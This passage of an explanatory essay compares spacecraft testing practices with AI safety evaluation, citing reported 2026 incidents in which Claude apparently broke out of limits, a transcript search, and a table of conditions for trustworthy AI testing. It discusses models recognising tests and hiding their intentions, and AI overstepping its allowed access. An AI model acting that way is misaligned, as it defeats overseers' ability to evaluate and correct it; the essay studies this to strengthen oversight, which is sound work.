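Finally, developers can keep records of almost everything, whereas Beagle 2's engineers waited eleven years for a photograph of their lander. After the four break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as serious. The first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed a whole set with internet access. Staff noticed the gap only while assembling material for METR, so the outside check was useful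 even before METR had read anything.

### Practices that carry over

Several habits of spacecraft engineers suit AI, each on a condition that their own hardware usually met without effort.

| Practice | Spacecraft example | Condition for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the acceptance test separate from the tools used to build | Webb's rule after Hubble | Developers use the test neither for training nor for choosing between versions |
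| Investigate every disagreement between measurements | The curved fringes that Perkin-Elmer ignored | Someone without a stake in the release date decides when the matter is closed |
| Test as you fly | Opening Mars Polar Lander's legs with the wiring corrected | The model cannot tell the test from real use, and the test cannot harm outsiders |
| Predict results before testing | Webb's models of its own test chambers | Developers choose a measurable behaviour and record the prediction in advance |
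| Keep a margin | Perseverance's parachute | Developers measure ability again before the next model uses the margin up |
| Assume the worst case | The search for angles that would saturate Schiaparelli's gyroscope | Some part of the argument still holds if the model recognises every test |
| Send data home throughout | Schiaparelli's 8 kilobits per second | The records include what drove the model's actions, and investigators can interpret them |
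| Bring in outsiders | Young's review of Webb | They see the important evidence and may publish their conclusions |
| Proceed in stages | Webb's two weeks of unfolding | Each stage risks only reversible harm, and people notice trouble faster than it grows |

The condition on worst-case analysis is the hardest to meet. If a model recognised every test and hid its intentions, most of the behavioural evidence would lose its value. The remaining evidence would be the limits on its ability, provided that testers had measured them with the model at full effort, and whatever researchers could read from its internal activity.

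AI companies can also postpone a deployment, as NASA postponed Webb's launch after Young's review. Their pressure to stay on schedule comes from competitors rather than a planetary launch window. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after the 2026 incidents so they could work on safety.
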